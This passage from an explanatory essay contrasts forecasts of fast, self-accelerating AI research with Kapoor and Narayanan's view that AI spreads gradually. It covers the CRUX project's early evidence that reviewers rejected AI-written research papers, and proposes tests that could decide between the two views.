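|---|---|---|
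| Pace of progress after a company hands its research to AI | Keeps increasing | Increases, then levels off as experiments and computing power run short |
| AI's original research | Soon good enough for expert reviewers | Stays well behind its performance on tasks with checkable answers |
| Gap between the leading company and its rivals | Grows, unless rivals steal its models | Stays at a matter of months |
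| Use of AI across the economy | Many industries change within a few years | Industries change at different times over decades |

The evidence in the first row isn't available yet. Faster progress at Anthropic in 2026 fits both views, since both allow for AI speeding up research to some extent.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) provides some early evidence on original research. It describes CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy tasks without easily checkable answers. When the agents tried to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' belief that there is a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checkable answers and those without. But it is only a first result, and companies may be using stronger models internally. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat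 the tests regularly so that anyone can see whether the gap closes.

The essay also shows how much the dispute has narrowed. Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Measuring self-improvement is the first item on the research agenda of their new organization, STABL. They still expect AI's effects on society to be limited by how fast people and organizations change.

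If no company has a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about the date but could still be right about what happens afterward. A better test would begin when a company relies on AI researchers alone. If progress there leveled off within two years, with plenty of money and no deliberate slowdown, the threshold argument would be very hard to defend. If progress kept accelerating and AI spread through most industries in that time, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about the point they have defended longest.

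Each side could also be right about a different part of the process. AI might improve explosively inside a few companies while hospitals and courts change at their usual pace. Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as an example: AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They think the useful question is how to speed up drug testing without making it less safe. For a patient waiting for one of those drugs, the date when regulators accept a quicker kind of trial could matter more than the date when AGI arrives.
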